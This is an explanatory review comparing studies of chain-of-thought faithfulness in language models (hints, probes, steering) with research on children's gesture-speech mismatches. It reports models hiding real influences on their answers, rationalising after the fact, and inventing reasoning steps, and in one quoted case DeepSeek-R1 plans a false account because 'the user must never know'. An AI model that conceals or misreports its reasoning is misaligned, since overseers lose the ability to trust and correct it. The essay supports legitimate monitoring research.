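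The researchers gave 15 models 4,834 pairs like this, with ten attempts at each question. They flagged a pair when the model did far better on one version than on the other and its mistakes matched a general leaning towards yes or no on that type of question. The chain of thought never mentions this leaning. They flagged 13.49% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 7.42% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a reasoning limit of 1,024 tokens.

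This 0.04% is not directly comparable with the 25% from the hint experiments, and it doesn't show that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is almost always open about influences. The 25% is a share of the answers that a hint had changed, while the 0.04% is a share of all the pairs, and on most of those the model had no contradiction to explain. The smallest rates are also hard to tell from zero. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of their questions are still ambiguous, and removing ambiguous questions had already lowered the highest rate from 19.6%.

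Larger rates need a different explanation. A model biased towards no may select that answer and then generate reasoning to support it, which would be post-hoc rationalisation. But a change in wording could also lead the model to recall different facts, such as two different release dates for the same film, and actually base its answers on them. Arcuschin and colleagues found that, among the eight models with enough cases to compare, a median of 52% of the flagged pairs involved changed facts and no change of argument. In a median of 18%, the model used the same facts and changed only its argument, as in the example about the river, so differences in recall can't explain those pairs.

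Probes could also partly detect the leaning in the activations before the reasoning began. Even so, an early leaning towards no might affect the answer by making the model recall facts that favour no. The written facts would then be false or selective, but they would still have helped to produce the answer.

### Hints inserted into the reasoning

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, planted the influence in the chain of thought instead of the prompt. They asked three reasoning models for lists in which one item almost always appeared, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. They then inserted a passage into the model's reasoning, written as the model's own decision to leave that item out. One version gave a hostile reason, that Einstein was human and the model hated humans. Another gave a milder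 reason, that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name. The models produced 45,000 lists, 30,000 of them with an inserted passage. Afterwards, the researchers asked the models why they had not mentioned the item.

| Measure | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists with the item, nothing inserted | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Lists with the item, hostile reason inserted | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
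| Lists with the item, milder reason inserted | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| Later explanations that gave the hostile reason | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |
| Later explanations that gave the milder reason | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |

The first three rows show that the inserted words changed the answers. They are weaker evidence that a model's ordinary reasoning changes its answers, because the inserted passage contained a direct self-instruction ("NO Einstein") and the models may just have followed it.

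The last two rows are about the explanations models gave later, whereas the earlier experiments examined the chain of thought. The inserted reason was visible in the chain of thought, but the models left it out of their later explanations. This is closer to Nisbett and Wilson's experiments on people than to a test of whether a chain of thought is complete. Some of the later explanations were plainly false. One was that Einstein had done most of his work before the twentieth century, although general relativity dates from 1915.

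Forgetting seems a poor explanation, at least in one conversation that Hao and colleagues print in full. Before answering the follow-up question, DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its reasoning that it recalled the real motive. It then planned a more respectable account and added that "the user must never know". Maier's participants gave no sign of knowing the real cause and hiding it. However, the DeepSeek-R1 conversation began with an instruction that the model's thinking was private and that the user could not see it without permission. The model may have taken this as a reason for secrecy, so the conversation does not show what it would do without the instruction.

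The placement of the words also mattered. When the researchers put a similar hostile passage about Abraham Lincoln in the user's message, DeepSeek-R1 left Lincoln off its list of presidents and readily explained that the user had told it to.

The exact disclosure rates are also doubtful because they may include lists with no omission to explain. The researchers report 30,000 follow-up answers, one for every list with an inserted passage, yet up to 44% of DeepSeek-R1's lists still contained the item. Including those lists would understate how often DeepSeek-R1 admitted the influence when there was one. The correction would be small for the two Qwen models, which nearly always left the item out.

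### Is leaving out an influence unfaithful?

Barez, Wu and colleagues use results like these to argue that a chain of thought is not an explanation of the model's answer. A Transformer does many computations in parallel, while a text presents a single series of steps. A convincing text may also lead people to trust an answer for the wrong reasons. Barez and colleagues accept that chains of thought are useful, but want researchers to check them against causal evidence before relying on them as explanations.

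Zaman and Srivastava reply that an explanation can leave something out without being made up. Their mediation experiment supports this in the case of the professor's opinion, which affected answers partly through reasoning that did not appear to mention it.

The results for other hints are less favourable to a general defence. In the small models, the direct effect of a hint was usually larger than its effect through the reasoning when the answer appeared in metadata, but usually smaller when black squares marked the answer. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that metadata gives the answer away, so the model has little need to reason. For Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, the metadata hint's effect through the reasoning was negative. Reasoning from runs with the hint made the hinted answer less likely when the hint was absent, so the reasoning can't have been what moved the model towards that answer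 in those runs.

Zaman and Srivastava's other main argument is that a model that fails to mention a hint once may mention it on another attempt. They generated 128 responses to each question and calculated the chance that at least one of a given number of responses would mention the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the chance for 16 responses was almost 90% for one small model, Gemma 3 4B, but below 50% for the other two. For the metadata and black-square hints, the chance barely rose with more responses for any of the three models. Zaman and Srivastava take the steady rise as a sign that the texts were incomplete rather than unfaithful.

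The rise does not show that, because any event that sometimes happens becomes more likely to happen at least once as the number of attempts grows. If a model mentioned the hint in 13% of its responses, independently each time, the chance of at least one mention in 16 responses would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. Someone reading a single response would still find no mention of the hint 87% of the time. The differences between hints are more informative, because they suggest that models mention a person's opinion more readily than a marking or metadata.

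In *Unfaithful chain-of-thought as nudged reasoning*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) suggest that an unmentioned hint may influence a model's reasoning gradually. On their view, the hint makes the model slightly more likely to recall one fact than another, to take one approach or to resolve a doubt in one direction. Each step may look reasonable, but together the steps lead to the hinted answer, so the model doesn't have to choose that answer first and then justify it. To test this, they put progressively longer parts of the reasoning into a prompt without the hint. The chance of the hinted answer rose gradually, as expected if the influence had built up over many steps.

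This account fits the indirect effects that Zaman and Srivastava found, and it could explain many of the reversed questions on which models changed their facts. It fits the metadata results less well, because much of that influence bypassed the text. It also does not easily explain cases in which a model makes a false claim about its own work. Arcuschin and colleagues describe a competition math problem in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to find every power for which a certain equation has whole-number solutions. The model tried one set of numbers for the second power, which failed, and then wrote that "after careful examination of the constraints" no solutions existed for the second power or any higher one. The final answer was right, but the text contained no such examination. When the researchers showed the same model this step in a new conversation, it judged the deduction obviously invalid.

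Explanations therefore both omit real influences and invent others, so the objection that they are merely incomplete applies only to the omissions. Omissions can be hard to detect by reading the text. If a hint nudges the reasoning by slightly biasing many steps, no single step has to be wrong, and even a careful reader may find no error. Comparing the answers with and without the hint can still reveal its influence, but only if someone already suspects it.

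## What do gestures show that speakers do not say?

Gestures can reveal ideas that no experimenter planted or suspected, because people sometimes show things with their hands that they don't mention. The psychologist Susan Goldin-Meadow and her collaborators have studied this mostly in children explaining how they solved a problem.

### One explanation, two procedures

*Transitions in Concept Acquisition* (Goldin-Meadow, Alibali and Church, 1993) describes a boy explaining his answer to 5 + 3 + 4 = _ + 4. The correct answer is 8. The boy said, "I added 5 plus 3 plus 4", which gives 12. But he pointed at the 5, the 3, both 4s and then the blank, as if he had added all four numbers, which gives 16. This is a gesture-speech mismatch. It would have been a match if he had also said that he added all four numbers.

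Children of nine or ten use fairly few procedures on these problems. *Knowledge Conveyed in Gesture Is Not Tied to the Hands* (Garber, Alibali and Goldin-Meadow, 1998) lists the six most common. The table applies them to the boy's problem.

| Procedure | Number in the blank | Typical gesture |
|---|---|---|
| Add all the numbers | 16 | Point at all four numbers, then the blank |
| Add the numbers before the equals sign | 12 | Point at the 5, the 3 and the left 4, then the blank |
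| Copy a number from the left side | For example, 3 | Point at the 3, then the blank |
| Make both sides equal | 8 | Sweep a hand across the left side, then across the right |
| Add the two numbers that appear only on the left | 8 | Make a grabbing movement below the 5 and 3, then point at the blank |
| Add the left side and subtract the 4 on the right | 8 | Point at the left-hand numbers, pull the hand down under the right 4, then point at the blank |

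One coder listens to the recording without the picture and decides which procedure the child described in words. A second coder watches without the sound and classifies the gestures, using a list of movements and meanings from earlier research. The jobs are separate because a coder who had just heard "I added 5 plus 3 plus 4" might see the same procedure in an unclear hand movement.

Researchers check the coding by having another person independently code some of the explanations. Garber and colleagues' coders agreed on 98% of the spoken explanations and 86% of the gestured ones. *Using Parasympathetic Activity to Gain Insights into Gesture and Learning* (Mangelsdorf, 2018), a later study of similar problems, reports agreement of 86% for speech and 75% for gesture. More than a quarter of the gestural responses in that study did not fit any procedure. Gestures are harder to classify than words,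 and coding errors will produce some false mismatches and hide some real ones.

Even if the coders agreed perfectly, they could be wrong about what the child meant. The boy might have pointed at the 4 on the right just because it was part of the problem.

### Which children are ready to learn?

Mismatches matter mainly because they seem to predict readiness to learn, meaning how likely a child is to benefit from instruction in a particular concept. Church and Goldin-Meadow reported this in 1986 for children aged five to eight. They tested conservation, the understanding that an amount stays the same when its shape or arrangement changes. In one task, an experimenter poured water from a tall glass into a wide dish and asked whether the amount had changed. One child talked about height, saying that "the dish is lower than the glass", but indicated width with her hand, forming a wide C near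 the dish and a narrower one near the glass. Children who produced many mismatches were more likely to improve after instruction than children who produced few or who seldom gestured.

Perry, Church and Goldin-Meadow repeated the test in 1988 with nine- and ten-year-olds and six equations like the boy's. The children all got every equation wrong and were then taught that the two sides must be equal. Afterwards they took one test with more addition problems and another with multiplication problems. The multiplication problems required them to extend what they had learned. *Is Gesture-Speech Mismatch A General Index of Transitional Knowledge?* (Perry, Church and Goldin-Meadow, 1992) reports that 62% of the 13 children who had produced mismatches in at least half of their explanations succeeded on both tests, compared with 25% of the other 24.

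These percentages stand for eight children and six children. The difference is statistically reliable, but would not have been if one of the eight had failed.

Earlier research on readiness to learn had classed children as "transitional" if they solved some conservation problems but not others, and had found that these children did better after training than children who had solved none. In 1977, the psychologist Charles Brainerd reanalysed many of these studies, comparing children's gains instead of their final scores. He found that the transitional children had improved no more than the others, and had scored higher after training because they already knew more when it began.

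Brainerd concluded that researchers should measure learning as progress from a child's starting level, and should use a different measure from the one they used to sort the children. If performance on a conservation task decides which children count as ready, performance on the same task can't also be evidence that they were ready.

The equation study meets both requirements. All the children scored zero at the start, so any correct answer was progress. The researchers grouped the children by their mismatches and measured learning separately, by their answers. Differences in age, school grade and mathematical ability did not explain the result.

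In the conservation study, children counted as improved only if they gave a correct spoken reason that they had not given before the instruction. This measure is not fully independent of how the children were sorted, because the sorting compared their gestures with their spoken reasons. Church later counted correct judgements about the amounts instead and got the same result.

### Do children recognise what they gestured?

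Adults who have not been taught to code gestures can find the same meanings in them as coders do, which suggests that coders are not reading meanings into random movements. In *Assessing knowledge conveyed in gesture*, Alibali, Flevares and Goldin-Meadow (1997) showed videos of 12 children to 20 teachers and 20 undergraduates with no such training. When a child's gestures and words differed, both groups frequently described a procedure that the child had not said, and it could often be traced to the gestures. For example, one child added 4, 3 and 9 aloud to get 16 but pointed only at the 4 and the 3, the two numbers that give the correct answer.

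The adults could still have shared the coders' mistakes, so Garber and colleagues tested whether children would accept answers from procedures they had expressed only in gesture. The fourth graders first solved and explained six equations. A second experimenter then wrote possible answers to similar equations on a blackboard and asked the children to rate each one as right, maybe right, maybe wrong or wrong. Each answer came from one of the six procedures in the table. Because the three correct procedures lead to the same number, the experimenter wrote an intermediate step for two of them, such as 3 + 4 or 12 − 5.

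The important results come from 17 children who, across all their explanations, expressed at least one of the six procedures in gesture but never in speech. The researchers left out an eighteenth child, who rated procedures he had not expressed above those he had. The rating scale runs from 1 ("wrong") to 4 ("right").

| How the child had expressed the procedure | Average rating of its answers |
|---|---|
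| In speech, with or without gesture | 2.99 |
| In gesture only | 2.05 |
| Not at all | 1.55 |

The children gave reliably higher ratings to answers from procedures they had gestured than to answers from procedures they had not expressed. Many of the gestured procedures were correct, but the pattern also held for wrong procedures alone, so recognising correct answers does not fully explain the ratings. The eight children who had gestured a wrong procedure rated its answers 2.31 on average, compared with 1.17 for answers from wrong procedures they had not expressed.

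This is good evidence that the coders' interpretations were broadly right and that the children could use the gestured knowledge in a task without gestures. A rating of 2.05 is almost exactly "maybe wrong", so on average the children doubted these answers, but less firmly than answers from procedures they had never expressed. The result therefore doesn't mean that they secretly believed in the gestured procedure.

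A child whose gestures don't match their words may still have correctly reported how they got their answer. In all 12 of the videos that Alibali and colleagues used, the child's answer fitted the procedure the child had described in words. Goldin-Meadow and colleagues likewise conclude that procedures expressed only in gesture do not appear to control the answer. A child who writes 12 and says "I added 5 plus 3 plus 4" may be correctly describing where the 12 came from while leaving out another idea. In the hint experiments, by contrast, people and models left out something that had changed their answers.

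### Ideas that appear in gesture first

If gestures reveal knowledge that a child is still developing, mismatches should be common while the child is learning and rare before and afterwards. In 1993, Alibali and Goldin-Meadow tracked fourth-grade children's explanations through a pretest and a period of instruction on equations. As the children learned, they typically first expressed one wrong procedure in both speech and gesture, then went through a period of mismatches, and finally expressed one correct procedure in both.

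Correct ideas also tended to appear in gesture first. Before instruction, 34 of the 58 children who gestured had expressed at least one correct procedure, 26 of them only in gesture, eight in both gesture and speech, and none only in speech. In the conservation study, most of the children who gave a correct reason aloud for the first time after instruction had already expressed that reason in gesture.

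However, mismatches do not always lead to learning. Church followed a group of children for several months without teaching them conservation, and many went from expressing two ideas about a problem back to a single wrong one. This suggests that a mismatch is a sign of unstable understanding, and whether that understanding improves may depend on what happens next.

### Are both ideas active while the child solves the problem?

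Goldin-Meadow and colleagues propose that children who produce mismatches have two ideas active at once. In their model, a child has a set of procedures and can express some in both speech and gesture, but others in only one. To explain an answer, the child picks a procedure from the set. If they can express it both ways, they produce a match. If they can only gesture it, they have to pick a second procedure to put into words, which produces a mismatch.

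Suppose a child can express two procedures in both speech and gesture, and a third only in gesture. If the child picks one of the three at random for each explanation, the chance of a match is 2/3, so we would expect four matches in six explanations. If the child instead picks one procedure to gesture and separately picks one to say, the chance that they are the same is (1/3 × 1/2) + (1/3 × 1/2) = 1/3, so we would expect two matches.

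Goldin-Meadow and colleagues made this calculation for each of the 58 children, 35 of whom they had classed as mismatching. The first model predicted 38, which is statistically indistinguishable from 35, and the second predicted 48. This supports the view that speech and gesture draw on a shared set of ideas. But the researchers identified each child's procedures from the same six explanations they were trying to predict. Predicting a new set of explanations would have been a stronger test.

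The model also describes only how children explain an answer they have already given. A child could solve a problem with one procedure and think of the second only when asked to explain the answer. The mismatch would then be no evidence of how the child solved the problem.

Goldin-Meadow, Nusbaum, Garber and Church tested this possibility in 1993 by asking children to remember a list of words while solving an equation, before they had to explain anything about it. Keeping two procedures in mind should take more effort than keeping one, and leave less capacity for the words. The children who had produced mismatches in an earlier set of explanations remembered fewer words than the others, although both groups got virtually all the equations wrong.

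This suggests that the mismatching children were making extra mental effort while they worked, not only when they explained themselves. The researchers link this effort to the kind of problem on which the children had produced mismatches, which makes a generally poorer memory a less likely explanation. But the experiment measured only effort, so it doesn't show how many procedures the children had in mind. A child who was unsure about a single procedure might also have had less attention to spare for the words.

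Mangelsdorf looked for signs of the same effort in children's heartbeats. The time between heartbeats varies as a person breathes, and this variation tends to shrink under mental effort. It was smaller in children who produced more mismatches, but the relationship was no longer statistically reliable after Mangelsdorf adjusted for each child's variation at rest. Among children who produced mismatches on some problems and not on others, the variation did not differ between the two kinds of problem.

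That last result fits better with a more lasting uncertainty about the concept than with the idea that each mismatch comes from an extra procedure active at that moment. However, Mangelsdorf took these measurements while the children were explaining their answers, not solving the problems, and anxiety can affect heartbeats in the same way as effort.

### Replications and failures

Several later studies have found that mismatches predict learning. Pine, Lufkin and Messer, who were not involved in the original experiments, studied children aged five to nine trying to balance wooden beams. About a third produced mismatches, and these children were more likely than the others to improve at balancing uneven beams. *Gestures can help children learn mathematics* (Seccia and Goldin-Meadow, 2024) describes a mismatch in which a child says that a beam balances "because it is in the middle" while making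 a gesture about weight at one end. Perry and Elder found a similar relationship in adults learning about gears, though Perry had also worked on the equation study.

However, mismatches did not predict who would learn in a 1991 study by Stone, Webb and Mahootian. The 15-year-olds in the study had to find out what makes a rod bend, and mismatches were common. Perry and colleagues calculated that, among the teenagers who could not do the task at first, 53% of those who often produced mismatches succeeded after training, compared with 44% of the rest.

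Perry and colleagues replied that Stone's team had left out explanations without meaningful gestures. They argued that these should count as evidence of a single idea, because the child expressed only one procedure, in words. They had already used this rule in 1988, so they did not invent it to explain away the new result. But when they reanalysed their own equation study without this rule, using Stone's method, 53% of the 17 mismatching children succeeded, compared with 38% of the 13 others, and the difference was no longer reliable.

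The reanalysis left out seven children who had never gestured. Both counts included 14 successful children, so none of those seven succeeded. Part of the original difference therefore came from children who did not gesture, rather than from a contrast between matching and mismatching gestures. Among the children who did gesture, the evidence that mismatches predicted learning is weak.

Perry and colleagues' other main objection was that Stone's training may not have taught a principle. They argue that mismatches predict only whether a child will grasp a principle. In earlier work by Perry, mismatching children learned no more than the others when the instruction covered only a procedure for solving the equations, and hardly anyone in either group could apply it to new problems. The objection is plausible, but researchers would have to decide which kind of training they are using before they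 see the results. Otherwise they could blame the training whenever mismatches failed to predict learning.

Mangelsdorf's study is harder to dismiss, because it came from Goldin-Meadow's own laboratory and used the same kind of equations. It included 79 children who got every problem wrong at the start, about twice as many as in the 1988 study. Those who produced more mismatches did slightly better after the lesson, but the relationship was not statistically reliable (p = 0.255). Mangelsdorf suggests that the sample may explain the difference, since parents brought these children to a university, while most earlier studies took place in schools. The lesson also differed, because all the children learned to say "I want to make one side equal to the other side", and some learned gestures to go with it. Errors in coding the gestures may also have weakened the relationship.

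A mismatch also does not necessarily reveal hidden correct knowledge. The boy with the four numbers expressed two procedures, and both were wrong. According to Seccia and Goldin-Meadow, children who produce mismatches like this are still ready to learn. If so, readiness to learn may depend on considering more than one idea, even if none of them is right yet.

Even if mismatches reliably predicted learning, that would not show that they cause it. Some children in Alibali and Goldin-Meadow's study learned to solve the equations without gesturing in either the pretest or the training, so mismatches can't be necessary for learning. They might only be a sign that children are uncertain and therefore open to instruction. They could also help indirectly, by changing how adults teach. Seccia and Goldin-Meadow describe a study in which eight teachers used a greater variety of strategies with children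 who produced mismatches. To find out whether gesturing itself helps, researchers have to control it, for example by asking some people to gesture and others to keep their hands still.

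## Do models hold answers that their written reasoning leaves out?

Models don't gesture, but researchers can look for unstated answers by training probes on the models' activations. Sometimes they can read the final answer from the activations before the text states it, or even before the model has written any reasoning. Sometimes the text keeps expressing doubt after the answer seems to have settled. In other cases, the activations separate right answers from wrong ones better than the model's output does.

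### Training and checking a probe

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, used a simple probe on yes-or-no questions. They gave a model 500 questions of one type and recorded its activations at the last token of each prompt, just before it began its chain of thought. They averaged the activations for the questions the model went on to answer yes, did the same for no, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result is a direction, meaning a pattern of differences across the activations. The more closely the activations for a new question match this pattern, the more strongly the probe predicts a yes.

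They tested each probe on 500 other questions and measured its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen yes case than to a randomly chosen no case. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

A probe has so many activations to choose from that it may get a high AUC by finding a pattern that exists only by accident. To rule this out, researchers shuffle the labels so they no longer match the examples, and check that the score drops. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) did this in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* with a probe for whether a conclusion followed from its premises. Shuffled labels would have matched the probe's real score at most about once in a thousand shuffles.

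A probe may also learn something specific to one task. In *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) found that activations carry information about whether an output is true, but that their probes generalised only between tasks that needed similar skills. Researchers therefore need to test a probe on tasks it was not trained on.

The wording of a question can also reveal the answer. Cox and colleagues asked models whether sentences contained anachronisms, such as a man using an iPhone at Iwo Jima. A classifier that saw only the words might predict the model's answer quite well. Researchers can train such a classifier and check how much adding the activations improves its predictions. Sometimes the activations add nothing. When Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions, ten features of the visible text, such as its length and format,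 predicted whether a conclusion was correct at least as well as the probes did.

### Answers that a probe can read early

Boppana and colleagues compared easy and hard questions using two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. The easier set, MMLU-Redux, mostly requires recall, while the harder one, GPQA-Diamond, contains graduate-level science questions. Probes using a single token's activations did little better than chance, so the researchers used a probe that combines the activations from all the text so far. They trained it on MMLU-Redux and tested it on new questions from both sets. They also gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the same unfinished reasoning and had it report which answer the reasoning had reached, if any.

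On MMLU-Redux, the probe was accurate almost from the start, and the automated reader matched its accuracy later. On GPQA-Diamond, both started near chance and improved together. The table shows the difference in how quickly their accuracy rose during the reasoning.

| Model | MMLU-Redux (easier) | GPQA-Diamond (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

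A value near 0 means the probe and the automated reader improved at the same rate. The values are not differences in accuracy, so 0.417 does not mean the probe was right 42 percentage points more often. The contrast between easy and hard questions is much weaker for GPT-OSS than for DeepSeek-R1.

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when a model keeps writing without revealing an answer it is already confident of. But they let the automated reader report that the text had not reached an answer, so that it would not solve the question itself. Their comparison shows that the text had not yet stated the answer, but not that only the activations could have revealed it, because on an easy question anyone who knows the answer can guess what a good model will say.

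Cox and colleagues tested five small models that reason when prompted but are not reasoning models. The probes made their predictions before the model had written anything. The table gives averages over the five models.

| Task | AUC of the probe before any reasoning | Change in accuracy with a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.996 | +1.2 points |
| Judging whether an action is acceptable | 0.996 | −0.2 points |
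| Judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible | 0.910 | +9.4 points |
| Deducing the order of objects | 0.748 | +9.7 points |

The answer was easiest to predict in advance on the two tasks where a chain of thought made little difference. We would expect this if the models worked out the harder answers while writing. However, the pattern does not hold for every model, and an answer can be fairly predictable in advance even when reasoning greatly improves accuracy. On the deduction task, a chain of thought raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%, the largest gain of all, yet the probe for this model was the best of the five (0.878).

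Reasoning models can show the same early signs. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied whether two such models would call a software tool, such as a function for setting the volume, or reply without one. Before the first token of reasoning, probes predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.9 in all four combinations of model and benchmark. The AUC fell early in the reasoning and then rose to nearly 1. The probes' early predictions matched their final ones over 80% of the time, so some decisions may have changed during the reasoning.

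*Why2Speak* (2026) reports a case where a model's decision did seem to form during the reasoning. The model had to decide whether to intervene in a situation. Before it reasoned, a probe predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.664, barely better than the 0.631 achieved from the text alone. After the reasoning, the AUC was 0.976. With reasoning switched off, a probe at the same place in the prompt reached 0.997. Without the text-only baseline, the AUC of 0.664 would have looked like modest evidence of an early decision.

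Early probes can also help researchers study hints that models use but don't mention. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) describes probes that predict, before a model starts reasoning, whether it will argue for a hinted answer. According to *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), which reviews this research, these probes did as well as or better than automated readers given the whole chain of thought.

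### Doubt after the answer has settled

In one multiple-choice question, Boppana and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe predicted the model's answer with over 90% confidence as soon as the prompt ended. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same.

Expressions of doubt were about twice as common when the model's internal answer was less certain. On 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux questions, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout the reasoning. In those texts, 2.0% of steps contained a reconsideration, a sudden realisation or a change of course, compared with 4.5% in the others. But these steps did not reliably come just before or just after a shift in the probe's prediction, so a particular "wait" is weak evidence that the answer is changing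 at that moment.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tracked the answer at each step in nine models on seven sets of problems. They passed activations from intermediate layers through the model's own output stage, which roughly shows the token those activations already favour. They counted the answer as settled once the correct answer's probability exceeded 0.3, then checked whether the text had mentioned that answer yet. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps. Of the mismatches, 58.0% were classified as text continuing while the internal answer stayed the same.

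In a separate test, replacing the text of steps that belonged only to this category changed accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, which was not a reliable difference. Replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered accuracy more. This supports the view that much of the later text was not needed for the answer.

The 61.9% figure is less reliable. Li and colleagues tracked the correct answer instead of the model's own, so a model that had settled on a wrong answer would count as undecided. They counted the text as having reached the answer as soon as it mentioned that answer, even if it was only listing the options. The results also vary between models in ways that are hard to explain. On one set of questions, agreement was 89.5% for Qwen2.5 7B, 19.3% for the 14B version and 89.7% for the 32B version. Differences in how these models word their answers may account for some of the variation.

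Li and colleagues also report that agreement tended to be lowest where a chain of thought helped most. This seems to contradict Boppana and colleagues, who found the widest gaps on easy questions. But the association Li and colleagues found depended heavily on one set of planning problems, and it was not reliable when they compared ranks instead of raw values. Boppana and colleagues' result is the better guide, because their probe predicted the answer the model actually gave.

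### Right answers that the output misses

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three models with seven to nine billion parameters about 1,700 factual questions, including which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if the model had not produced it. They then measured how often a score ranked a correct answer above a wrong one.

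For the B58, Gemma 2 9B's candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, making eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. In three pairs, the model was more likely to generate the correct answer than the wrong one. When asked to check each answer, in five pairs it was more likely to call the correct answer true than the wrong one. A probe trained on other questions scored the correct answer higher in all eight.

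Gekhman and colleagues say a model has hidden knowledge when its activations can be used to rank answers better than any score based on its output probabilities. Across all questions, a probe using the activations scored 40% higher on average at ranking answers than the best output-based method, with gaps from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On 7.2% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although none of the model's 1,000 attempts had been right.

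However, the researchers could try only three output scores. They had also trained the probe on answers labelled right or wrong, which gave it an advantage over all three scores and may explain some of the gap.

Villuri and colleagues argue that most hidden knowledge of this kind is present in the output probabilities. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. The model said yes every time, but only half of the conclusions followed. A probe could tell valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964, even for forms of argument that were not in the probe's training data. But the model's output probabilities were nearly as informative. Although it always gave "yes" a higher probability than "no", the margin was generally wider when the conclusion was valid, and this margin alone gave an AUC of 0.887. Requiring a wider margin before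 counting an answer as yes raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

For the 8B version of the model, the probe's advantage over the margin shrank from 0.076 to 0.008. Part of the probe's success also came from the conclusions alone, since a probe without access to the premises still reached 0.817.

This reply does not fully rebut Gekhman and colleagues' result. They compared how answers were ranked, and moving a threshold changes which answers count as yes without changing their ranking. Villuri and colleagues' finding that the probe ranked answers only slightly better than the model did is relevant to that result, but it comes from logic problems and may not hold for obscure facts.

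Other studies also suggest that activations often add little information. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding activations to information from the output raised the AUC for spotting errors by 0.0016 to 0.0596. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), activations improved predictions of correctness over prompt features by at most about three percentage points, which was within the noise.

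Activations may be more useful when a model withholds an answer. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapted a police method that checks whether a suspect reacts more strongly to a true detail of a crime than to made-up ones. Across eight models, the test identified the correct answer to a question from a set of candidates with an accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87, where chance was 0.25. The score stayed high when a model withheld an answer it had learned, and fell when further training had removed that knowledge.

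Both Gekhman and colleagues and Villuri and colleagues had the models answer without reasoning in writing first, so their main results do not show that a chain of thought would have left the information out. When Villuri and colleagues let Qwen3-0.6B reason in writing, its accuracy rose to 90.2%, about the same as the probe's 89.8%. The reasoning may have helped the model use information already in its activations, or the model may have worked out the answer afresh.

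### A readable answer need not be a used answer

A successful probe may detect information that the model does not use, or that only correlates with the cause of the answer. To test whether a probed direction affects the answer, researchers change the activations along that direction and observe the output, a method called steering.

Cox and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations at every token the model wrote. For comparison, they made an equally large change in a random direction perpendicular to it. Adding the probe's direction changed more answers than the random change did in all 20 combinations of model and task. Random changes also reversed many answers in the smaller models, in some cases about half, the rate we would expect if the model were just guessing.

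Steering changed the reasoning as well as the answer. One model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player to support the claim that a sentence about him was plausible. An automated judge classified a sample of 200 texts in which steering had produced a wrong answer. In 47 of them, false statements led to the answer, and in 40 the statements were true but did not support it. Another 108 had both faults, which suggests that steering often just damaged the reasoning.

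Cox and colleagues argue that when true statements precede an answer they do not support, something other than the text must have changed the answer. That is reasonable for those 40 texts, but in the 47 with invented facts, steering may have changed the text, which then changed the answer. The researchers also kept steering while the model wrote its final answer, which may have changed that answer directly without altering any earlier decision.

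Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment with one reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B. Steering had almost no effect, even on the anachronism task, where the probe's AUC was above 0.9. This is their clearest case of a probe reading an answer that the model was not shown to use. They suggest that reasoning models depend more on what they write. The method may also have been a poor fit for this model. *ChainSearch* (2026) points out that even if a model uses the direction a probe finds, steering along it may not be the best way to change the output.

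Esakkiraja and colleagues had more success with reasoning models. At the strongest settings, steering reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions about calling a tool, depending on the model, the benchmark and whether the change was toward or away from calling the tool. Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only tool available set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B explained that it could not play music, but when steered, it produced reasoning that led it to set the volume to 100.

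At the strongest setting, steering reversed 26–62% of Qwen3-4B's decisions when the model reasoned first and only 18–29% when it did not. The researchers describe the reasoning as rationalising a decision already made, but if it did only that, it should not have made the decision easier to reverse. The reasoning probably contributed to the reversals, although a longer response also gave the researchers more tokens to steer.

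Li and colleagues tried to remove the correct answer's direction from the activations of a 32B reasoning model working on planning problems. This switched up to 55% of answers between right and wrong, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds because they tested only 20 problems and reported whichever of four strengths had the largest effect. Only the weakest strength removed the direction. The others reversed it, leaving it up to nine times its original size. They also took the direction from the model's output stage, so changing it in a late layer is close to changing the answer itself.

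### How similar are probes and gestures?

Like the coders who watched children's hands without hearing their words, a probe turns a hard-to-read signal into a definite answer or procedure. Both need checks that the signal really carries that meaning. But the coders worked from a list of movements with agreed meanings, whereas a probe learns from examples labelled with the result it has to predict, so it will use any information that helps predict it, including clues in the question.

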